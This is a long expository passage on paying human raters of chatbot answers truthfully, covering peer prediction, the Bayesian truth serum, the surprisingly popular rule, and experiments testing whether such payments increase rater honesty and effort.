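RLHF mostly uses comparisons, which don't fit the methods above because those methods treat items as interchangeable. If a rater prefers answer A to B and B to C, that is evidence about how A compares with C. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use this connection to set raters' payments.

Suppose a rater says that answer A is better than answer B. The developer finds a third answer, C, to the same prompt, and two peers who have compared C with the others. The rater

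- gains $1 if the peer who compared C with B says that C is better
- loses $1 if the peer who compared C with A says that C is better.

If A is better than B, then C is more likely to beat B than to beat A, so the gain is more likely than the loss. (If the rater prefers B, the same rule applies with each "better" changed to "worse".) Suppose raters pick the better of any two answers 80% of the time. A rater who prefers A and reports it then has a 56% chance of the gain and a 44% chance of the loss, and earns 12 cents on average. Reporting B instead loses 12 cents on average. If everyone always picks the first answer on the screen, the gain and the loss cancel.

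Each rater has to make only one comparison, and the developer needn't know how good the answers are. The method does need sets of three answers in which every pair is compared. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so a developer would have enough answers for this.

The proof depends on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, a majority larger than either of those prefers A to C. The Bradley–Terry model behind most reward models has this property. Assuming only that some majority prefers A to C isn't enough. Chen and colleagues give an example in which 90% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C. An honest rater there loses about 11 cents per comparison if raters can't tell in advance which answer is which. This could happen with chatbots if raters easily spot the better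 of two similar answers but struggle to compare very different ones.

To see how much such violations matter, Chen and colleagues took rankings of ten kinds of sushi, collected for other purposes from 249 Japanese women with similar backgrounds, and calculated what the women would have earned. Only 69% of the possible sets of three kinds satisfied strong transitivity. Even so, 76% of the women would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half when random answers replaced everyone's real ones. Results for all 5,000 people in the dataset were similar.

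The other dataset covered 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. The payment rewarded agreement with a friend and penalized agreement with a stranger, since friends tend to have similar tastes. Most users (76%) would again have earned a positive amount when asked whether they listened to Lady Gaga. For the Beatles, the figure was 68.5%, not far above the figure for random answers.

Both tests suggest that the payments can still favour real answers over random ones when the data fit the theory only roughly, but the tests are weak evidence about incentives. Nobody in either dataset was trying to earn these payments, and the only dishonest strategy tested was answering at random. The sushi payments were also averaged over 100 random draws per person, so chance would have much more influence on the payment of a rater who made a single comparison.

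### Different beliefs and different outputs

Raters may well disagree about how often a model makes mistakes. This is a serious problem for Miller and colleagues' original method, but the methods that subtract agreement largely avoid it. Under those methods, a rater only has to believe that when they see a fault, a peer is more likely than usual to see one too, and doesn't need to know the fault rate.

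Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, need almost as little and can reward stated probabilities as well as yes/no reports. They treat a peer's report as a noisy version of the truth and correct for the noise. If peers are right 80% of the time, the payments are

if the peer reports a fault: (0.8 × score if faulty − 0.2 × score if sound) / 0.6

if the peer says "fine": (0.8 × score if sound − 0.2 × score if faulty) / 0.6

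where the scores come from any proper scoring rule. When the output is faulty, the peer says so 80% of the time, and the average payment works out to exactly the score for a faulty output. The rater therefore expects the same payment as if an auditor had checked. The developer estimates the peers' error rates from the pattern of reports across many outputs, and needs to know in advance only whether more or fewer than half the outputs are faulty. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the method recovered the forecasters' true accuracy better than other peer-prediction methods did.

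All the methods that use several items assume that the items look alike before anyone examines them, which isn't true of chatbot answers. Suppose half the answers are medical advice and half are recipes, and raters flag every medical answer and pass every recipe without reading them. They always agree on the same output but only half the time on different ones, so each earns 50 cents per answer, compared with about 6.5 cents for honest work in the earlier example. The developer can prevent this by taking both outputs from the same topic, so that raters who judge by topic alone earn nothing. But each topic then needs enough outputs of its own, and these take longer to collect for rare topics.

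Raters may also differ from one another. Correlated agreement tolerates differences in skill, as long as the table of signs is the same for every pair of raters. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) mentions a version that sorts dissimilar raters into groups. Opposed tastes are harder to handle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a rater may gain by misreporting if both peers want the opposite from a product. They expect raters to agree more about the quality of a chatbot's answers than about politics. That seems right for factual accuracy but doubtful when the answers are about politics.

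### Contact between raters and the cost of reading

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters don't know who their peers are. A developer can keep names secret, assign peers at random and shuffle the order of outputs, so that a plan such as "flag every third answer" doesn't lead raters to flag the same outputs. These precautions work against individuals who might collude with a peer. They are less useful if a large group has agreed on a rule in advance, since any two of its members may be matched.

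Peer prediction also requires raters to care only about their payments, which is why Hossain and colleagues didn't use it to check evidence in their markets. They cite work showing that payments have to rise to outweigh outside interests. This requirement is less of a problem for routine checks of chatbot answers, because raters with no stake in an AI company are easier to find than traders with no position in a market.

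Paying raters enough to read carefully costs more than the proofs suggest. The proofs usually rely on the developer multiplying all payments until reading is worthwhile. If careful reading costs a rater $1.25, as in the earlier examples, and honest work earns 6.5 cents for each dollar at stake, the stakes must be about $19 per answer. A careful rater would then make $125 on average from 100 answers, but would have roughly a 15% chance of owing the developer money at the end. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that a fixed fee can rule out negative payments. Here that fee would be another $19 per answer, for five minutes' work. A smaller fee would make losses rare over a long batch, but still possible.

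The cost rises as the model improves. If raters have accuracy p and a share π of outputs is faulty, the average honest payment for each dollar at stake is

2(2p − 1)² π(1 − π)

With p at 80%, this is 6.5 cents when 10% of outputs are faulty but only 0.7 cents when 1% are, so the stakes would have to rise from $19 to about $175 per answer. One remedy is to send raters only the outputs that an automatic filter flags as suspicious. If half of those are faulty, stakes of $7 per answer are enough, but raters never see the faulty outputs that the filter misses.

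### Agreeing on something cheaper than quality

The most damaging objection is that the payments reward agreement about anything that varies between outputs, and raters can usually agree more easily on something other than quality. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of students who grade essays by length or by average syllables per word. People rating chatbot answers could do the same. Suppose they all flag the shortest 26% of answers, so that the overall rate of reported faults looks normal. They agree every time on the same output and 61.5% of the time on different ones, so each earns 38.5 cents per dollar at stake. That is about six times as much as they would earn for honest work, and they only have to glance at each answer.

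If everyone else reads carefully, a rater gains nothing from using a cue unrelated to the others' verdicts. But length is often related to them, because longer answers tend to look more helpful. If judging by length alone earns half as much as careful reading, the developer has to double the stakes to make reading worthwhile. Raters might also all settle on length without discussing it, since it is one of the first things people notice about an answer.

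Shnayder and colleagues reply that low-effort cues do no harm when the payment for honest reports is higher than the most that any cue could earn. This condition holds when raters agree closely about quality and quality varies a lot, for instance when half the answers contain an obvious error. It is less likely to hold when errors are subtle and rare. Liu and colleagues assume that raters' signals are independent once the truth is fixed, because if raters share side information, no mechanism can guarantee honest reports without access to the ground truth.

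The usual recommendation is therefore to obtain some ground truth. According to Shnayder and colleagues, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose having someone check a random fraction of reports. They say in their paper's subtitle that peer prediction "makes things worse". The earlier numbers show how that could happen. Suppose raters have settled on judging by length, the stakes for peer comparisons are $19, and an expert replaces the peer on 1% of answers. The stakes on those audited answers would have to be about $8,000 to persuade one rater to start reading, because they must outweigh what the rater earns by agreeing with peers about length. If the developer dropped the peer payments and paid only for audited answers, stakes of about $1,160 would be enough.

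In Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof, a few trusted raters eliminate uninformative equilibria. This works against raters who say "fine" every time, because they earn nothing and even a slight chance of being compared with an honest peer makes reading the output more attractive. It doesn't help much when raters judge by length, because they already earn a great deal and an occasional honest peer barely reduces their pay.

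A developer can control for a known cue, such as length, by comparing only answers of similar length, just as it would with topic. The method described earlier for catching raters who copy a chatbot controls for the chatbot's verdicts in the same way. But the developer has to think of the cue before the raters do, and each cue it controls for leaves fewer answers in each group for estimating how often raters agree by habit.

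## Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

The peer-prediction methods that subtract agreement on other outputs need many similar outputs to compare. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, can work with a single output because it asks each rater both to answer a question, such as whether a chatbot's reply is misleading, and to predict how many raters will give each answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the raters predicted.

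### The two parts of the score

Let x_k be the share of raters who gave answer k, y_k the average share that the raters predicted, and p_k the share that one particular rater predicted. That rater's scores are

information score for giving answer k = ln(x_k / y_k)

prediction score = Σ x_k ln(p_k / x_k), summed over all the answers

The average y_k is a geometric mean, so a single very low prediction can lower it sharply. The prediction score is the logarithmic scoring rule again, with the raters' answers in place of the truth. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

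Suppose 40% of raters answer "yes" when asked whether a reply is misleading, and every rater had predicted that 25% would. Those who said "yes" score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and those who said "no" score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. "Yes" scores higher even though most raters said "no". Everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction.

The developer multiplies the prediction score by a weight, α, and adds it to the other score. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which uses the serum as a training reward, notes that all raters' scores add up to zero when α is 1. The raters then in effect pay each other, so the developer has to add a fixed fee to make the work worth doing.

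### Why honesty is an equilibrium

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the idea with a survey question about whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have done it tend to think it is more common than other people do. They should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group's average prediction, since that average includes the guesses of people who have never done it. By the same reasoning, people who have never done it should expect "no" to be more common than predicted.

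In the previous section's example, where 10% of outputs were faulty and raters were right 80% of the time, a rater who saw a fault expected 38.5% of the others to report one, and a rater who saw none expected 21.6%. At a dollar per point, in a very large crowd of honest raters, their expected information scores are:

| Rater saw | Says "fault" | Says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | +12.7 cents | −31.3 cents |
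| No fault | −16.5 cents | +3.5 cents |

These methods depend on people treating their own view as evidence about other people's. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would wear a sign saying "Repent" around campus. Those who agreed also gave higher estimates of how many others would agree, and dozens of later studies found the same pattern. Psychologists at first treated it as a bias, but it is also a reasonable inference from a sample of one.

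The serum also weakens the incentive to judge answers by length, which was the worst problem for the methods in the previous section. If all raters flag the shortest answers and know that the others will too, they predict the votes perfectly and both of their scores are zero. With α at 1, honest raters also average zero, so careful reading earns the group nothing extra. With α at 0.5 and a dollar per point, honest raters in the example average about 3 cents, while those who judge by length still get nothing. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a group that agrees in advance on a symmetric answering rule can't get a higher information score than it would by being honest. But honesty isn't the only equilibrium, as Weaver and Prelec acknowledge, and 3 cents may be too little to persuade a group that judges by length to start reading the answers.

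### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that raters share a common prior, but the developer doesn't need to know that prior, whereas Miller and colleagues' original method required it. Under this assumption, raters who see the same thing should make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real people do this, since like-minded respondents' predictions vary considerably.

When raters hold different beliefs about one another, lying can have a higher expected score than honesty. Suppose a rater sees a fault but thinks the other raters are careless, and so expects only 20% of them to report it. If this rater thinks the average prediction will be 28%, the expected score is about ln(0.20/0.28) = −0.34 for reporting the fault and ln(0.80/0.72) = +0.11 for saying "fine". Experts who know that their knowledge is rare could easily be in this position.

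Bayesian truth serum also requires raters' private signals to be independent given the truth. Suppose 40% of raters would call a reply misleading if they all judged it themselves, and everyone predicts 40%. If a quarter of them secretly copy the answer of a chatbot that says the reply is fine, only 30% say "misleading". The copied answer then scores ln(0.70/0.60) = +0.15, while an honest report of "misleading" scores ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29. The serum therefore rewards copying until raters learn to account for it in their predictions.

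Finally, the crowd must be large enough that no single report noticeably changes the totals. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three raters in which honesty is not a rater's best strategy. Applied to chatbot answers, the example has all three raters believe that an answer has a 70% chance of being misleading. They also believe that a rater would suspect a problem in 80% of misleading answers and 10% of sound ones. A rater who suspects a problem therefore believes there is a 76% chance that another rater does too.

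To score this rater against one of the others, the small-group version of the serum estimates the share of "yes" answers from the one remaining person's answer. It adds an imaginary "yes" and an imaginary "no" to avoid dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. If the remaining person says "yes", the estimated share is two out of three, or 67%. But that person predicted 76%, so "yes" seems less common than predicted even though every real answer counted was "yes". The rater expects to score −0.45 by being honest and +0.30 by lying about the answer. With the same beliefs in a very large crowd, Witkowski and Parkes put the scores at +0.19 for honesty and −0.24 for lying. The crowd size needed for honesty to score higher depends on the raters' prior, which the developer doesn't know.

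### A version for three raters

Witkowski and Parkes's robust version works with as few as three raters. To score rater A's answer, the developer takes rater B's prediction and moves it up if A said "yes" or down if A said "no". The developer then scores the result as a forecast of rater C's answer. If B predicted a share y, the distance moved is y or 1 − y, whichever is smaller, so the forecast stays between 0% and 100%. The payment uses the quadratic scoring rule, under which a forecast q earns

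2q − q² if C says "yes"

1 − q² if C says "no"

This rule gives a higher score on average the closer the forecast is to what A believes. Suppose B noticed no problem and predicted 34%. If A answers "yes", the forecast becomes 68%, and if A answers "no", it becomes 0%. If A noticed a problem, then A, given what B's prediction implies, would put the chance of a "yes" from C at 66%, so "yes" brings the forecast much closer. "Yes" is also closer if B noticed a problem too and predicted 76%. A doesn't see B's prediction, but does better by being honest in both cases. In the example where the original serum failed, A's expected score is 0.79 for an honest answer and 0.66 for a dishonest one. The developer also scores A's own prediction by the same rule and adds the result.

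The robust version never makes payments negative, and it lets a developer score raters in groups of three as they finish. The original serum has to hide everyone's answers until the last rater is done, a drawback for a live signal. The robust version still assumes a common prior and handles only yes/no questions, though Mytsyk and colleagues credit Radanovic and Faltings with extending its guarantee in 2013 to questions with more than two answers.

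### Choosing an answer instead of paying for one

The serum determines how much raters are paid, but a developer still needs a way to combine their answers. Majority vote is one option. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed another that uses the serum's comparison between actual and predicted votes. Their surprisingly popular rule selects the answer whose share of the vote exceeds its average predicted share, and it involves no payments. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the rule assumes respondents don't answer strategically. Prelec and colleagues suggest adding the serum's payments where people might try to manipulate the result.

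The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and people who say no expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the rule selects it.

Could a developer get the same result by asking people how sure they are? Prelec and colleagues show that it couldn't, with idealized versions of the Philadelphia question and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

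| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, but the correct answers differ, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions differ because people have different background knowledge about the two cities.

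The rule provably works for ideal respondents. Suppose people know that 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% would if it weren't, but don't know which is the case. Everyone's prediction of the yes vote is a weighted average of these two numbers, so it lies between them. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual yes vote is 67%, and the predictions are too high. In general, an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, so people who are unsure underestimate the vote for the correct answer. With three or more options, several answers can get more votes than predicted, and the rule needs a more complicated formula.

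### How well the rule works

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes/no judgments about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 judgments for which they measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

The art results are the most relevant to oversight. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and allowed for it, so a majority vote counted the same knowledge many times over. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. Raters who know that a model is usually right could miss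 its rare faults in the same way.

The improvement depends heavily on the questions. The rule reduced errors by 48% for state capitals, where every question asked whether the state's largest city was its capital, which invites the kind of mistake the method is suited to correct. For trivia the reduction was 14%, even though the researchers had selected questions so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. Respondents mostly predicted nearly even splits on these questions, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority. A developer whose raters are usually right should expect fewer corrections than in these tests.

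Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried the rule on future events, for which nobody can simply know the answer:

| Events and forecasters | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| The same games, top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
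| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| The same races, high scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| The same races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did best among people with proven knowledge, but the differences were small. The advantage among the football experts was two and a half games, and Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

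An earlier football study, *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games*, looked more favourable until Lee, Danileiko and Vi fixed a coding error in a corrigendum. The rule had picked the winner in 170 of 256 games, not 174, which they describe as slightly worse than a plain majority. The rule can overturn a correct majority on a small margin. Forecasters expected 20% of the group to pick the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, and 22% did, so the rule chose the Browns, who lost.

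The largest gains come from rankings. With the original method, people ranking five items would have to predict the share of votes for each of 120 possible orders, so *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) asks for much simpler predictions, such as the most common order. *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) used this approach with 1,152 people on Mechanical Turk, who ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price. It measured accuracy with a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the truth.

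When people ranked four items at a time, adding their predictions raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.54 under a method that counts head-to-head wins. In one five-item format, it rose from 0.08 to 0.85. When people gave only a top choice and a predicted top choice, adding the predictions made one of the three voting methods slightly less accurate. The large gains may partly reflect a weak baseline, because the votes alone did surprisingly badly. Even for sets of five countries, one of the easier tasks, they gave a correlation of only 0.14 when people ranked all five.

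### A fluent answer that is false

Suppose a chatbot cites a court case, and one in ten of the cases it cites is invented. If this one is invented, 20% of raters will know enough law to recognize that. If it is genuine, 1% will wrongly call it invented. Raters who call the case invented should then predict that 14% of the crowd will call it invented, and the other raters should predict 2.6%.

If the case is invented, 20% of the crowd say so, but the average prediction of that share is 4.9%, so the rule rejects the answer. A majority vote would approve it by four to one. If the case is genuine, 1% call it invented and the average prediction is 2.7%, so the rule approves the answer. The rule is right both times, and the developer doesn't need to know which raters are the lawyers.

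Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong dose for a new drug, and no rater knows the right one. About 3% of raters flag any confident medical answer, right or wrong, and everyone expects this. In a panel of 100, four or more raters will flag the answer 35% of the time by chance, exceeding the predicted 3%. The rule would then reject about a third of such answers, whether they were right or wrong. A majority vote would approve them all, so it would at least not reject any correct ones. The developer could require the vote to exceed the prediction by five percentage points, which would cut the rejection rate to about 1%. The rule would still easily reject the invented court case, but it would almost always approve the wrong dose.

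A single lawyer in a crowd of 100 is a harder case. If 3% of the raters flag answers out of habit, the lawyer raises the expected number of flags from three to four, a difference well within chance variation. Reliably distinguishing 4% from 3% would take roughly 5,000 raters, and their average prediction would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point.

Later methods try to give such a person more influence. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* notes that the original rule doesn't always give more weight to better-informed people, and reports that a version based on confidence did better on 500 problems. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, ask each person for a probability P and a prediction M of the others' average probability, then weight the person's forecast by

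|P − M|

Suppose the lawyer is 95% sure that the case is invented and expects the others to average 10%, while the other 99 raters say 8% and also expect 10%. The lawyer gets a weight of 85 and everyone else a weight of 2. The combined estimate is 34%, compared with 9% for a simple average. The version that Martinie and colleagues tested adds a final step that pushes estimates away from 50%, which would lower this one to 16%. An estimate of 16% is still high enough to justify sending the answer to an expert.

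In a test where 459 people judged 500 true-or-false science statements, this method scored over 6 points better than a simple average on a 100-point scale based on the Brier score. It showed no advantage on the easiest questions, where nearly everyone is an expert. The weights measure how far people think they differ from the crowd, not whether they are right. A rater who was just as sure that a real case was invented would have as much influence as the lawyer.

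## Do these payments make people more honest?

The proofs behind peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum assume people maximize their average payment and expect everyone else to be honest. Experiments on real people are less encouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review of more than 25 such mechanisms, calls the evidence that they make reports more accurate "sparse and generally weak" and doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business.

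These mechanisms are meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, so researchers can't easily tell whether the payments have made anyone more honest. Weaver and Prelec got around this by showing people a list of names and terms, a third of them invented, and asking which ones they recognized. Anyone who claimed to recognize an invented item was lying, careless or mistaken.

### Promising to reward the truth

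In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 117 students said which of 60 items they recognized. Some earned a flat 25 cents per item, and others earned an amount based on their truth-serum score. Some students in each group also received 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie.

| Payment | Real items recognized | Invented items "recognized" |
|---|---|---|
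| Flat fee | 58% | 24% |
| Flat fee plus a bonus for each claim | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum plus a bonus for each claim | 56% | 16% |

The serum cut false claims by almost half among students without the bonus and by about 70% among those with it, but it didn't correct honest mistakes. Of the students paid through the serum alone, 54% still said they recognized "interjunction", an invented grammatical term, and 43% said they recognized a third "Sister Act" film that doesn't exist. These are the items most like a chatbot's plausible errors.

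*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* tested the method on about 3,900 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker flipped a coin five times in private and earned an extra cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. Workers on ordinary pay reported 43% tails, and those in the truth-serum group reported 47%. In a similar experiment with dice and about 3,000 people, the serum again reduced exaggeration but didn't eliminate it.

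The scoring formula may have contributed little to these results. Frank and colleagues told the truth-serum groups that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth telling and that the top third of scorers would receive a bonus, but didn't explain how the scores worked. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it needs no real mechanism, as long as people believe the claim. With fair coin flips, one person's result gives no information about anyone else's, so the theory gives no reason to expect the true result to score higher. In the dice experiment, some workers could see the current score of each possible answer, but this brought no significant improvement over the announcement alone.

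The promise that honest answers earn more isn't always true, because what an answer earns depends on how everyone else answers. Weaver and Prelec calculated truth-serum scores for people who were offered a bonus for exaggerating but no payment based on those scores. In that group, claiming to recognize an invented item would have scored higher on average than denying it. People who do this work regularly may discover such exceptions and stop believing the promise. According to the 2024 review, a study by Barrage and Lee found that the promise made only women and inexperienced participants more honest.

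The best evidence that the formula itself can matter comes from a small experiment. Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people by their scores without explaining what the payments rewarded or asking for honesty. The participants saw their earnings after each item, and they claimed to recognize fewer invented items as they went along. By the last quarter of the list, they made significantly fewer false claims than the earlier flat-fee group. However, Weaver and Prelec used fixed scores from the earlier truth-serum group, so the participants were in effect learning an answer key. On a real panel, the scores would depend on the current raters' answers.

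### Two stricter tests

Two registered reports have tested the truth serum, and neither found the expected benefit. A journal accepts a registered report based on its plan, before anyone has collected the data, and then publishes the results whatever they are.

Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 706 people in the UK how strongly they agreed with seven statements on topics such as torture, modesty and free will. Schoenegger had found in an earlier study that the serum changed the pattern of answers to four of these items, but in the new study it made no significant difference to any of them. One item narrowly missed the strict significance threshold, and the study was too small to rule out weak effects. Participants also had little reason to lie about their views. Since nobody knows their real opinions, even a clear difference wouldn't have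 proved that the serum made them more honest.

Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, used statements about social hierarchy, sexism and older people that participants might be embarrassed to agree with. They expected the serum to increase agreement among their 877 participants, but agreement was lower than under a flat fee. Paying one group half of the bonus midway through, to show that the promise was real, made no difference.

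Taken at face value, the results show that the serum made people less candid. But Neville and Williams acknowledge that they may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. For example, many people may agree by reflex that younger workers are more productive, then disagree on reflection. Also, the pattern of answers changed significantly on only four of the ten statements, and on one of those it moved in the direction Neville and Williams had expected.

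One possible explanation for these mixed results is that the payments help mainly when there is a bias to overcome. In a survey of health and happiness, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022, *Incentives in surveys*) found that the serum had no effect when people started from a blank form. When an answer was already selected, people tended to keep it, and the serum reduced this tendency on the happiness questions but not on the health questions. Raters who approve almost every chatbot answer out of habit have a similar bias, so the serum might help more with them than with people stating an opinion on free will.

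### Honesty, effort or second thoughts

If people paid by the truth serum give better answers than people on a flat fee, the improvement could have three causes. The payment may make them less willing to lie, it may make them try harder, or having to predict other people's answers may lead them to reconsider their own. In the last case, a developer could ask for the predictions and leave out the payments.

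Predicting other people's answers doesn't seem to explain much of the payments' effect. Schoenegger and Verheyen had one group make these predictions alongside each of their own answers, with no bonus. This group's answers differed significantly from the flat-fee group's on one of seven statements, in a comparison the researchers hadn't planned, and other statistical tests found no differences between any of the groups. In Weaver and Prelec's experiment with 117 students, the flat-fee group answered the same prediction questions as the truth-serum group, so the predictions can't account for the difference in false claims.

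There is better evidence that these payments increase effort. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) tested a simpler payment that participants could fully understand. Someone who answers "yes" earns the share of people who say "yes" minus the share that everyone expected beforehand, and someone who answers "no" earns the opposite amount. If 60% of people were expected to say "yes" and 82% do, people who said "yes" earn 22 pence each and those who said "no" lose 22 pence each. Like the truth serum, this rewards answers that are more common than expected.

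The researchers recruited 210 students and showed them ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls. In each pair, one box was the "actual" box, and the students had to guess which. Before guessing, they could see one ball from the actual box if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Everyone received £3.25. One group received nothing more, another won 20 pence for each right guess and lost 20 pence for each wrong one, and the third made peer bets.

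Compared with students on the flat fee, those in the peer-betting group chose to do the counting 14 to 16 percentage points more often, and those paid for correct guesses 23 points more often. The peer bets therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the gain from an answer key without using one, although the sample was small and their true effect could be anywhere from about 5 to 27 points. The bets made students work harder, but there was hardly any dishonesty to correct, because students in all three groups who had seen a ball usually chose the box it pointed to.

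This experiment is probably the best guide to ordinary rating work, because most raters have no reason to lie about a chatbot's answer but are tempted to skim it. The truth serum may also have made people more careful in an earlier experiment by Weaver and Prelec. Participants spent 7 minutes 23 seconds on the questionnaire with the truth serum and 6 minutes 28 seconds without it.

Payments can also overcome a motive to lie. Roth and Rigol (2016), in *Paying for the Truth*, asked farmers in India to report on their neighbors and told them the reports would help determine who received cash prizes. Without payments for accuracy, the farmers lied in favor of family and friends. Paying for accuracy improved their reports, whether Roth and Rigol judged accuracy by checking the facts later or by comparing the reports with those of other farmers. Raters who want a particular model to succeed have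 a similar conflict of interest, but the helpfulness of an answer is harder to check than facts about a neighbor.

The peer-betting team also tested its method on behavior people might prefer to hide. During the pandemic, it asked 642 students in the UK whether they had been in situations that broke the official Covid-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. The forecast for each bet was the previous week's percentage. Students admitted to such situations 8 to 11 percentage points more often with peer bets than with a flat fee. Another group saw the same percentages but received a flat fee, and its answers didn't change significantly, so thinking about other people's answers again doesn't seem to explain the difference.

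However, students in the first week could have profited by lying. The forecasts came from a flat-fee survey, so anyone who expected the bets to make other people more candid could have made money by answering "true", whatever they had done. In the second week, the forecasts came from people who had made bets, and the difference remained, so lying for profit is a less likely explanation. But the bets had no effect in a version that asked whether each thing had happened at least twice. Baillon and colleagues suggest this is because repeated lapses are more embarrassing to admit.

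### When people can see how they are paid

Most people paid under the truth serum never learned how it worked. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues explained their payments in full and got much worse results. They adapted an early form of peer prediction into a game that nearly 2,000 people played on Mechanical Turk. This form includes Miller and colleagues' original method as a special case.

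In the game, players take the role of children at Halloween. They visit a house that gives out either mostly M&M's or mostly gummy bears, but they don't know which. Each child secretly receives one candy and tells a clown what kind it was. The clown can't check, so he pays each child based on how their claim compares with the others'. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of earlier claims. Each player's bonus was their average payment per round.

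| Payment rule | Bonus if all are honest | Bonus if all make the same claim | Players honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical claims pay well | $0.91 | $1.20 or $1.50 | about 15% |
| Identical claims pay slightly less than honesty | $0.90 | $0.80 | 20% |
| Identical claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | 16% |
| Flat payment | $0.90 | $0.90 | about 67% |

Under the first rule, about 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, which paid the most, and only 5% ended with everyone being honest. In another version, M&M's and gummy bears paid the same if everyone claimed them, and 36% of games settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy. The last two peer rules in the table stopped this coordination, but no game under them ended with everyone being honest. More than half of the players under the second rule made claims almost at random, possibly because they couldn't work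 out what to do. Under the third, players earned an average of 57 cents, more than if they had all been honest.

The comparison favors the flat payment in several ways. Players on the flat payment played alone, and the instructions presented false claims as acceptable. Telling the truth also took no effort, whereas a rater on a flat fee can save several minutes by not reading a long answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more work than gaming the payments.

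The later methods that subtract agreement on different items should also do better than the rules in this game, but few people have tested them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes one forecasting experiment that used a version of correlated agreement. The experiment found no significant difference between payment schemes, but the participants did worse than random guessing, so they may have had no information to reveal. The review also describes two studies of a related method, one with students grading each other's work and one with online workers, which both found small improvements.

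Even a payment that compares reports with the facts can encourage false reports when people see how it works. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn and asked them to report the chance that the urn was red. The payment followed the same quadratic rule as the robust truth serum, but students earned a chance of winning $8 instead of a sum of money. A report of 80% gave a 96% chance of winning if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue, while a report of 70% gave 91% and 51%. If the probability of red is 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time overall and a report of 70% wins 83% of the time. Students who saw the chances for each urn often reported a probability closer to 50% than the one they had been told. Lowering a report from 80% to 70% reduces the chance of winning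 by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue, so it may have felt like a sensible hedge.

Students who saw no figures gave far fewer false reports, with no systematic bias. Another group became less accurate as it learned the figures from feedback after each round. Raters with the same tendency would overstate the chance of a rare fault, which could lead a developer to block good answers.

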